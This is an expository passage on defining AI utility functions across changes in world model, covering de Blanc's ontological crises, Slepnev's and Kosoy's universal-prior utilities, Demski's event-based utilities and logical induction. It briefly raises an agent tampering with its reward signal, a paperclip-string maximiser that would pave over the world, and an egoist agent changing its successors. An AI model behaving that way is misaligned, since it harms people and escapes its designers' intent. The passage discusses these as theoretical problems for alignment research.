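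One can avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of what the agent perceives, since its inputs stay the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does this by trying to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, objects that the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may tamper with it. Anyone who agrees needs a way to translate a utility function from one description of the world to another.

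### From an old model to a new one

De Blanc considers an agent whose programmers wrote its utility function for one model of the world, and which has since found a more accurate model. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Actions change the state, perhaps with some randomness, and the state determines how likely each sensor reading is. For every new state *s*, de Blanc's method finds a probability distribution φ over the old states, and the utility of *s* is the average of the old utilities:

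$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{r}\varphi(r\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(r).$$

For example, an old model of a house might have two states, warm (utility 1) and cold (utility 0), while the new model has three: hot, mild and freezing. If φ matches hot to warm, freezing to cold, and mild to each old state with probability ½, then mild has utility ½.

The method uses a computer search to find φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, that together minimize the total mismatch between the two models. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor readings should agree too.

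De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each old end to its new counterpart, and split the new middle cell between the two old inner cells with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. As hoped, the right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0.

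If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, however, the new middle cell would have had a utility of 0.503. This number measures how well the middle cell fits a goal that was written without it. It doesn't reflect doubt about the corridor, because it would be the same even if the agent knew exactly which cell it was in. Although φ consists of probabilities, it works as part of the agent's preferences.

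The method matches states only by how they behave, ignoring their names, so it can fail even when both models have two states. Suppose a closed cupboard contains a lamp, and a button outside switches it on or off. The agent can't see the lamp but wants it on. Matching the new "on" to the old "off" gives predictions as good as matching it to the old "on", so the method can't recover what the agent wanted. De Blanc calls the approach ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

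More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied when a translation must exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden quantities, and prove conditions under which one agent's quantities must be a function of the other's. The result still holds if the conditions are met only approximately. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this a "first answer". The result doesn't cover the corridor example, where the agent changed its predictions as well as its concepts. It also doesn't help a designer who has to write the utility function before there is a second model to translate into.

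### Valuing strings of bits

Vladimir Slepnev, in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), suggested valuing finite strings of bits instead of universes. The universal prior gives every string a weight. If *p* is a program of |*p*| bits that prints the string *x* and stops, it adds 2^−|*p*| to the weight of *x*:

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x}2^{-|p|}.$$

The weight *P*(*x*) of a string *x* is the chance that a general-purpose computer would print *x* if someone chose the bits of its program by tossing a fair coin. The designer picks a string that describes the shape of a paperclip and tells the agent to maximize that string's weight. The designer specifies both the string and *P* without referring to the laws of physics.

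It makes sense to ask an agent to increase this mathematical quantity because some of the programs in the sum simulate universes that contain the agent, so what they print depends on what it does. Suppose a program simulates our universe and then prints a description of the object at a certain place. If the agent puts a paperclip there, the program prints the paperclip string and adds to that string's weight. Otherwise it prints something else. Nesov's agent, whose utility is a number defined by axioms, similarly looks for the action associated with the highest value.

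Slepnev expected that such an agent, given an internet connection, would "pave over our world" to make it look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. He worried that well-meaning people might use the method to promote happiness, by working out which descriptions of the brain correspond to it and telling an AI to raise their weight. He thought that even if this worked, we would lose many other things people value. The method helps an agent find what the string describes, but it doesn't tell a designer which things are worth describing.

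Finding it may also take a long program. A physical record of a computer's memory looks nothing like the data stored there. One of Slepnev's readers thought a fairly short program could convert the record into the data, but another suspected that in many cases the instructions for finding and reading the memory would be longer than a description of the universe and the data together. A test proposed in the discussion for anyone who doubts the difficulty is to run a computer built inside the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, and try to read its memory from the raw grid.

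### Laws and locations in one sum

A program that prints a string found in some universe has to specify both the universe's laws and the string's location. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that picks out the observer. The program's length is the sum of the parts' lengths, so its weight is the product of their weights.

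| Bits for the laws | Bits for the location | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2^−150 |
| 120 | 10 | 2^−130 |

The second program has more complicated laws but 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. Weight depends only on total length, so a bit that specifies a law reduces it by the same factor as a bit that specifies a place. Slepnev's proposal therefore treats empirical and indexical uncertainty as one kind. Lewis did the same with centred worlds, and a two-part program in effect describes a centred world.

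Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates how long the second part might be. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth takes another 3, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111. Hutter is writing about how to choose between physical theories, and proposes choosing the one with the shortest combined description of its laws and the observer's location.

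Leaving out the location would give absurd results. A very short program can write 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary forever. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as writing it out. For the same reason, a paperclip string that turns up by chance somewhere in an endless sequence adds almost nothing to *P*.

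Each place where a string occurs adds a term to the sum, so two equally accessible copies weigh twice as much as one. Doubling the number of copies has the same effect as shortening the description of each copy's place by one bit. Under the same laws, one paperclip in a place that takes 10 bits to specify is worth 2^40 paperclips, about a trillion, in places that take 50 bits each. Finney takes such weights to indicate which observer one is likely to be. In Slepnev's proposal they are caring weights, which measure how much the agent wants a paperclip in each place.

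Slepnev also considered an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples, and so tries to minimise |*P*(*A*) − *P*(*B*)|, where *A* is a paperclip string and *B* a staple string. Suppose paperclips have a total of 5 units of weight and staples 9 across the programs the agent can't affect, and the agent can add 4 units in any mixture. It will make only paperclips. If the other programs had been in balance, it would have made equal amounts of both. Like the agent that cared about the product of the chocolate in two universes, this agent can't value its own universe separately.

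### Gliders in any universe

Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) again assigns utilities to whole universes, but represents each universe as an infinite sequence of bits, weighted by a version of the universal prior. The set of all such sequences stands in for Tegmark's multiverse of all mathematical structures. The utilities must be bounded. Otherwise, because a short program can specify an extremely large number, they could grow much faster than the weights shrink, and the average would usually be infinite.

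Kosoy's example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, but cares less about later ones. To extend its preferences to the wider multiverse, Kosoy chooses a way to read any sequence of bits as a history of the grid, even if that history breaks the rules. The new utility function counts the gliders in the parts that follow the rules and subtracts something for every cell that doesn't.

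Somebody may be running a Game of Life on a laptop, even though our universe isn't one itself. A program could generate a record of our physics, and a second, shorter program could extract the laptop's grid from that record. Together they print a sequence that reads as a history of the game, so the agent cares about the gliders on the laptop. If extracting the laptop's gliders takes 60 bits, they count about a million times as much as gliders in the same universe that take 80 bits to extract.

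For human preferences, Kosoy suggests replacing the Game of Life with the model of the world that people are born with or acquire as small children, which is mostly about humans, their emotions and how they interact. The agent would then care about anything that a simple program can decode into those concepts, including biological people and computer simulations of their brains. Kosoy sees a slight resemblance to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which even scattered dust contains a mind if read the right way. The weighting removes most of the strangeness, because a program that finds someone's life story in the atoms of a rock has to contain nearly the whole story itself. If that takes a billion bits, the person in the rock has a weight of about 2^−1,000,000,000.

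Kosoy's sequel, *The Role of Physics in UDT*, considers what happens once the agent has a theory of physics. The theory may encode the universe differently from the utility function, so the agent can't apply one directly to the other. De Blanc looked for the single best translation, but Kosoy adds up the results of many short translation programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A longer translation can still contribute more than a shorter one. If a 10-bit translation gives an outcome a utility of 0.2 and a 12-bit translation gives it a utility of 1, the longer one contributes 25% more to the total.

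One of Kosoy's readers thought that most of the work would be recognising high-level objects in a low-level record, and pointed out that real computers make errors, such as when a cosmic ray hits them. Kosoy told another reader that the program for extracting a laptop's grid would be fairly simple, because the physical world seems to encode the cells naturally. That is plausible for gliders, which have an exact definition. But nobody has written down the childhood model of people and their feelings, and until somebody does, the translation programs have no defined target. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel later let the description of physical states vary between hypotheses and work out which computations the universe runs, so that an agent can care about those computations.

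### What distant places are worth

If an object's weight falls with the number of bits needed to locate it, the agent will care about the distant future even if its designer wrote a steep discount. Suppose its utility function halves the value of a glider with every step, so that a glider 1,000 steps ahead counts for 2^−1000. Another program could discard the first 1,000 steps and print the rest, which would put the glider at the beginning. If the instruction to discard those steps takes 20 bits, the glider's weight is about 2^−20.

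The agent cares more about moments that are easier to describe. A typical step number around 2^50 takes about 50 bits to write, but 2^50 itself has a much shorter description. If that description takes 20 bits, events at step 2^50 count about a billion times as much as events at a typical step of similar size. Eliezer Yudkowsky had found a similar idea of Dai's "really suspicious", and Dai came to doubt that one should care more about a distant period only because its date is short to write.

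Kosoy answered that without a penalty for distant places, the agent's utility would be dominated by *Boltzmann brains*, which form when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. They are extraordinarily rare, but a large enough universe contains more of them than ordinary people. If one region in 2^100 has such a brain and the universe has 2^200 regions, there are 2^100 of these brains, and an agent that counted every brain equally would care about little else. But if each brain takes about 200 bits to locate and is therefore given a weight of 2^−200, their total weight is only 2^100 × 2^−200 = 2^−100. Making the universe larger doesn't increase that total, because each brain's weight falls as fast as the number of brains rises.

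Dai agreed that some penalty was necessary but asked why it should be this one. A penalty that grew smoothly with distance could also keep the total finite, without favouring round numbers. Dai thought complexity might only limit how much a finite being can care about different parts of a universe, without determining how much it should care.

Kosoy pictured a computer that runs on random bits and whose outputs are the universes. Periods of time that are easy to locate often appear at the start of an output, so they exist in more copies. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality was like this, and why only the output should matter. To print what happens at a distant time, the program still has to compute everything that came before. The objection is serious because the people in the unprinted part of the run live the same lives whether or not the program prints them.

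### The choice of programming language

Like the weights that Dai considered for simple universes, all these weights depend on the programming language. If another language adds 25 bits to the program with 120 bits of law and 10 of location, that program's weight falls to 2^−155. If the other program's length stays the same, the ranking reverses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that the choice of language matters little for prediction. When the prior is used to predict a sequence that a program generates, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

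An agent that acts on the prior has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer could follow, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some tiny threshold. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but never rewards it again once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary one. The agent then expects at most 1/101 from deviating, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

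AIXI learns from what it observes, whereas an updateless agent keeps its original weights permanently. One of Kosoy's readers made a related point about choosing how to encode the Game of Life. A bad encoding leads a predictor to make only a limited number of errors, but no evidence can correct a utility function. Kosoy replied with three encodings under which the agent's actions would affect the number of gliders in much the same way. Dai had also asked how anyone could know which universal computer, and so which language, sets the weights. Kosoy answered that one can treat only the product of weight and utility as meaningful, so choosing a different language amounts to choosing a different utility function. On this view the agent isn't making a mistake, but the designer still has to choose a language and may have no idea how the choice will affect what the agent does. Dai's *Open Problems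 Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) asks whether the need to choose means that complexity is subjective, and leaves the question open.

### A utility that nobody can calculate

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. An agent could run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that print the paperclip string. The total would rise towards the string's true weight, but the agent would never know how much was still missing, because no general method can tell which unfinished programs will eventually print the string.

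So even an agent that knew the laws of physics and its own location would be unsure how much utility its actions had. Suppose it has found programs that give the paperclip string a weight of 0.0100 if it takes action 1 and 0.0080 if it takes action 2. An 8-bit program is still running, and would add 0.0039 if it printed the string. The agent is sure that this program won't print the string under action 1, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it will under action 2. Action 2 has an expected value of 0.0103, so the agent chooses it. If the agent later proves that the program would never have printed the string, it learns that action 1 had the higher utility all along.

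The agent has learned something about its own utility function, as Nesov said of calculating Omega's digit, so Kosoy's formula takes two averages. The inner average is over all universes and locations, with fixed weights. The outer average is over whatever the agent hasn't calculated about the inner one, and only this outer average changes as the agent thinks. Logical uncertainty is therefore still a matter of belief, as in Dai's theory, but the belief is now about value.

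Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to general utility functions and ask how it should value such a program. The usual answer treats the missing output as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance of what comes next, and consider an agent that assumes the worst about it.

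The two views can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, the first step's payment counts half, the second's a quarter, and so on. Action 1 pays 1 at every step. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the output ends before it pays. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the output ending means the agent has died, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means the agent doesn't know what comes next, the agent fills the missing steps with the lowest possible reward, which here is 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

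A universal utility function also can't express every wish. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. Kosoy imposes a weaker condition of the same sort. Both conditions exclude the simple wish that someone press the button at some time, because a history with a very late press agrees for a long time with one where nobody ever presses it.

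Dai also worried about universes that no program can generate. Suppose aliens gave us a device that could always correctly determine whether a given program would ever stop. No computer could do this, so a universe containing the device would have no weight in Kosoy's scheme. Kosoy thinks that only computable things exist at the most basic level, and that a simpler hypothesis would always explain the device, such as that it answers correctly whenever a proof exists. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before building this assumption into an AI that might be unable to reject it later by reasoning. If the assumption were false, the AI would be wrong about the device and would also give no weight to anyone living in the same universe.

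## Giving utility to events instead of whole worlds

Dai and Kosoy both assign utilities to complete histories of universes. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent doesn't need to value complete histories. He accepts expected utility but rejects a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, an agent's preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate that function.

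On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and needs a new one if physicists replace quarks with vibrating strings in their theories. De Blanc tried to solve this problem.

### A button with no deadline

Requiring that a computer could calculate the function also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent lives forever and has a button. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as an endless string of digits, with 1 for each day it presses the button and 0 for each day it doesn't. Only the string of all zeros has a utility of −10.

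No program can calculate this function, because a program must answer after reading finitely many digits. Suppose a program reads a million digits of the all-zero string and correctly prints −10. Given a string whose first 1 is at digit 1,000,001, it reads the same million zeros and prints −10 again, although the correct value is 10. Any computable utility function has to be continuous, which is the condition Wyeth and Hutter used to guarantee a best policy.

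One of Demski's readers replied that he had chosen a bad set of worlds. Two would be enough, "the agent presses the button at some time" and "it never does", and a utility function over two worlds is easy to compute. Demski answered that the agent only sees whether it pressed the button on a particular day, so it needs a way to connect those observations to the two worlds. The reader would have the agent use its probabilities to do this, which works but only moves the difficulty from the utility function to the agent's beliefs.

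### Utilities that average

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. They give a probability and a utility to each *event*, meaning anything that might be the case, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I will press the button". If A and B can't both happen, their utilities must satisfy

$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

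For example, if A has a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 10, and B has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 0, then "A or B" has a utility of (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4.

On the reductive view, the agent would calculate the 4 from the utilities of all the worlds in which A or B happens. Jeffrey and Bolker let the agent start with the 4 and fill in details later, as long as the numbers are consistent. A world would be an event that settles every question, but the theory doesn't need any such events. Bolker's axioms even assume that one can always divide an event further, as "it rains" divides into "it rains with thunder" and "it rains without thunder". Demski thinks this is closer to how people imagine possibilities, since they can always add another fact.

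The button example is now easy to handle. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will first press it on day 1, ⅛ on day 2, and so on. Each day without a press rules out one of these possibilities.

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −7.78 |
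| 10 | 0.999 | −9.98 |

The agent can calculate every row without searching an endless string for a 1. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

An event's utility can change when the agent learns something, even if its values stay the same. If it learns that A is false, the utility of "A or B" falls from 4 to 0. Ben Pace, a reader of Demski's post, recognised this from experience. When he lost interest in playing a video game with a friend, it felt like learning what the evening would be like, without separately judging how good that was. Another reader, Alex Mennen, noticed two steps, first estimating what would happen and then how good it would be. The averaging rule fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from a change in an event's utility whether the agent's values have changed.

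Preferences among events may not even determine which part of an agent's attitude is belief. Suppose one agent gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, with utilities of 1 and −1. Another gives heads a probability of ¾ and a utility of ⅔, and gives tails a probability of ¼ and a utility of −2. Both give the toss as a whole a utility of 0. We get the second agent's values from the first's by multiplying each event's probability by 1 + *U*/2, where *U* is the event's utility for the first agent, and dividing its utility by the same factor. If every event has a utility above −2 for the first agent, the two agents rank all events in the same order, however finely we divide them. We saw a similar trade-off with Dai's caring weights, where choices revealed only the product of weight and value.

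### Prices for unproved sentences

The averaging rule doesn't tell an agent how probable an unproved mathematical statement is. If logically equivalent statements count as the same event, "the googolth digit of pi is even" is the same event as either "1 + 1 = 2" or "1 + 1 = 3". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to give such statements probabilities that improve over time.

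"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market that sells shares in every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read its price as a probability. A slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list each day. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell, and the market has to trade with them at those prices.

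Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

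Prices in such a market have to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can find. Suppose late digits of pi are too hard to predict, but shares in "this digit is a 7" sell for 30 cents. A trader can sell one share for each of many digits and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If "this digit is even" sells for 60 cents and "this digit is odd" for 50 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.10 and pay out only $1, whatever the digit is. A trader could keep profiting by repeating either trade on later digits, so the price of each possible digit has to approach 10 cents, and the prices of "even" and "odd" have to approach a total of $1.

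*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to show that the price of each sentence eventually settles. If the price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

It is not obvious that a market can satisfy every trader, because the traders respond to the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so traders will buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they will sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must therefore do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more traders each day, and finds prices at which the supertrader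 doesn't trade.

The market also works for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but neither X nor Y alone. A trader buys ten shares in X at 20 cents each and ten in Y at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "X or Y" is on the list of theorems, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. The trader counts as having gained at least $5, even though nobody will ever find out which shares pay.

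Many of these possibilities are impossible worlds. The possibilities on each day are all the assignments of "true" and "false" that fit the theorems proved so far and obey the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". An assignment that gets the googolth digit of pi wrong may stay among them for a long time. But the market uses these assignments only for scoring, so the agent doesn't have to imagine each one or give it a utility.

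The guarantees apply only in the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and left prices on other days unchanged, the market would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore would not help an agent that had to act on day 23.

### Expected utility as a price

Garrabrant and colleagues extend the method to *logically uncertain variables*, which are exactly defined quantities that may not have been calculated yet. To estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, the agent can average the prices of the sentences "it is above 0", "it is above ¼", "it is above ½" and "it is above ¾". If these prices are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.55. The agent uses smaller steps over time.

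Demski suggests treating utility as a quantity of this kind. The agent then needs only estimates that traders can't easily exploit, not a function from worlds to numbers. Trading can also enforce the averaging rule. Suppose a ticket for an event pays the agent's utility if the event happens and nothing otherwise. With the probabilities and utilities from the earlier example, the ticket for A is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the ticket for B is worth 0. A ticket for "A or B" pays exactly as much as the other two together. If it cost 3, a trader could sell it, buy the other two for 2, and keep 1. Its price should therefore be 2, and dividing by the probability of "A or B", which is 0.5, gives a utility of 4 again. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's estimates eventually satisfy sums like this one, as long as the quantities lie within known limits.

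### Three kinds of sentence in one market

"The digit is even" is already a mathematical sentence. To include observations, we can add sentences that the axioms don't constrain, such as "the first reading is high" and "the second reading is high". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities predict such sequences at least as well as the universal prior, up to a constant factor. A logical inductor can therefore also assign a probability to "the law is so", if the law affects what the agent will observe.

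For an agent that starts from its own point of view, "I am the clone" seems to be just another sentence. Suppose the agent gets a prize worth 12 only if the digit is even, the law holds and it is the clone. If these are independent and each has a probability of ½, the prospect is worth 12 × ⅛ = 1.5. Learning that one of them is true doubles this to 3, whichever one it is.

The unification works well for the digit and the law, since each has the same answer for everyone in the agent's world. But "I am the clone" is true when the clone thinks it and false when the original does. If both copies use the same market, a share in that sentence can't have a single value. Each copy could have its own market, or the market could settle the bet separately for each copy, but the right price may then depend on how many bets count, as it did for Sleeping Beauty. The theorems about logical induction don't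 resolve this, because the mathematical language they use can't express "I".

### Keeping a utility function over familiar things

In the comments on Demski's post, Kosoy agreed that an agent shouldn't need to know microscopic physics before it can have preferences, but saw no need to give up utility functions. The function can apply to a coarse, familiar description of the world, such as one in terms of people. When the agent learns physics, it gets a more detailed theory of what will happen to those people, but its utility function stays the same. The householder who measured comfort in caloric would have avoided trouble by valuing warm rooms from the start.

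Demski doubted that people have one familiar description. He compared an economist, for whom only individual satisfaction has value, with a hippie who talks about good and bad energy. Someone who sees merit in both views can't just average them, because the views differ on what there is to value. Demski thought reconciling them would take philosophical work that might never finish, just as a logical inductor never finishes improving its prices. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. An AI would have to learn how they change, Kosoy argued, because no mathematical theory of rationality would predict it.

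Kosoy's reply shows that changes in physics are not enough reason to abandon utility functions. Demski later accepted that his post had argued only for an alternative that might be more useful.

Kosoy also pointed out that the button was easy to handle only because of the probabilities Demski chose. Suppose instead that someone tosses coins to write a random computer program, and a machine presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. We can simulate this for as many days as we like. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, called *Chaitin's constant*, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. So an event can have a utility that nobody can calculate, even if we don't use worlds to define it. A logical inductor would still give an estimate, but with no guarantee that it approaches the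 right number.

Kosoy also objected that preferences like the one about the button may leave no best policy. Demski's original button has one, which is to press it at once. But if pressing it on day *t* is worth 11 − 1/*t* and never pressing it is worth −10, waiting one more day is always better, as with Wyeth and Hutter's button. Demski would accept a policy that falls only slightly short. Pressing the button on day 100, for example, is worth 10.99, and no policy reaches 11.

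This makes the lack of a best policy less serious, but the agent still has to carry out its plan. On day 10, pressing the button is worth 10.90. Waiting is worth 10.97 if the agent is 99.9% sure that it will press the button on day 100 and otherwise expects never to press it. If it reasons the same way on every later day, it never presses the button, although it would have to become more and more confident as the gain from waiting shrank. Demski admits an agent using logical induction could procrastinate forever in some cases where delay has a real benefit, because it could keep believing that it would eventually stop and nothing it observed on any day would prove it wrong. Kosoy's continuity condition avoids such cases, but it excludes the wish that someone press the button at some time, which seems perfectly intelligible.

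### When the other copy's choice matters

The utility of "I am the clone" may also depend on what the original does. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red button and a green one, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. We can give the same choice to an original and a clone who want to maximise their joint winnings.

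Suppose the clone knows that it is the clone and thinks there is an 80% chance that the original will press red. The clone's choices are then worth

$$\text{green: }0.2\times\$10=\$2\qquad\qquad\text{red: }0.8\times\$5=\$4.$$

If the clone were instead certain that the original would press green, pressing green would be worth $10 and pressing red would be worth nothing. So "I am the clone and I press green" has no fixed utility. As with the vaccines, only a description of what both copies do has a fixed utility.

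This alone doesn't set indexical events apart. The utility of "I leave my umbrella at home" also changes with the chance of rain, and the averaging rule allows for that. But the weather doesn't depend on the walker's decision, whereas the original and the clone may choose by the same reasoning. If the copies think exactly alike and neither knows which one it is, then "I press green" implies that the other copy does too. The averaging rule then correctly gives green $10 and red $5. If each knows which one it is, it may treat the other's choice as settled, and both may press red.

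Dai's first updateless agent chose one action at a time and could make this mistake. He corrected it by having the agent choose a whole policy. Both versions can assign utilities to events in the same way, but the second compares events such as "both press green" and "both press red", so it doesn't have to guess what the other copy will do.

### What trust in a successor assumes about utility

The red and green buttons come from work on when an agent would leave its later self unchanged. In the proofs in that work, utility is a quantity *u* whose value the agent may not know. The agent estimates *u* with its original probabilities, assuming it follows a certain policy or takes a certain action. The proofs use only expected values given particular statements, which Jeffrey and Bolker's theory also provides, so they don't require the agent to calculate *u* for a complete world.

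The proofs assume that the agent's situation is *fair*, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. A fair situation can punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses a whole policy never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and so has the same expected utility. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues need further assumptions to rule out failures like the one with the red button.

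They hope to extend these results to agents that are unsure about mathematics. One obstacle is that a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that describes all those prices is too long to be among them. They conjecture that requiring expected values to add up properly for such long sentences too would help, but they have not yet used this requirement to prove a theorem about trust.

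The proofs also assume the same *u* for the agent and its successor. An agent that wants both copies to do well can meet this condition. Dai's egoist can't if its utility is "the pleasure I get", because after the copying that phrase refers to a different quantity for each copy. The egoist would therefore want to change its successors even in a fair situation and with coherent utilities for events.
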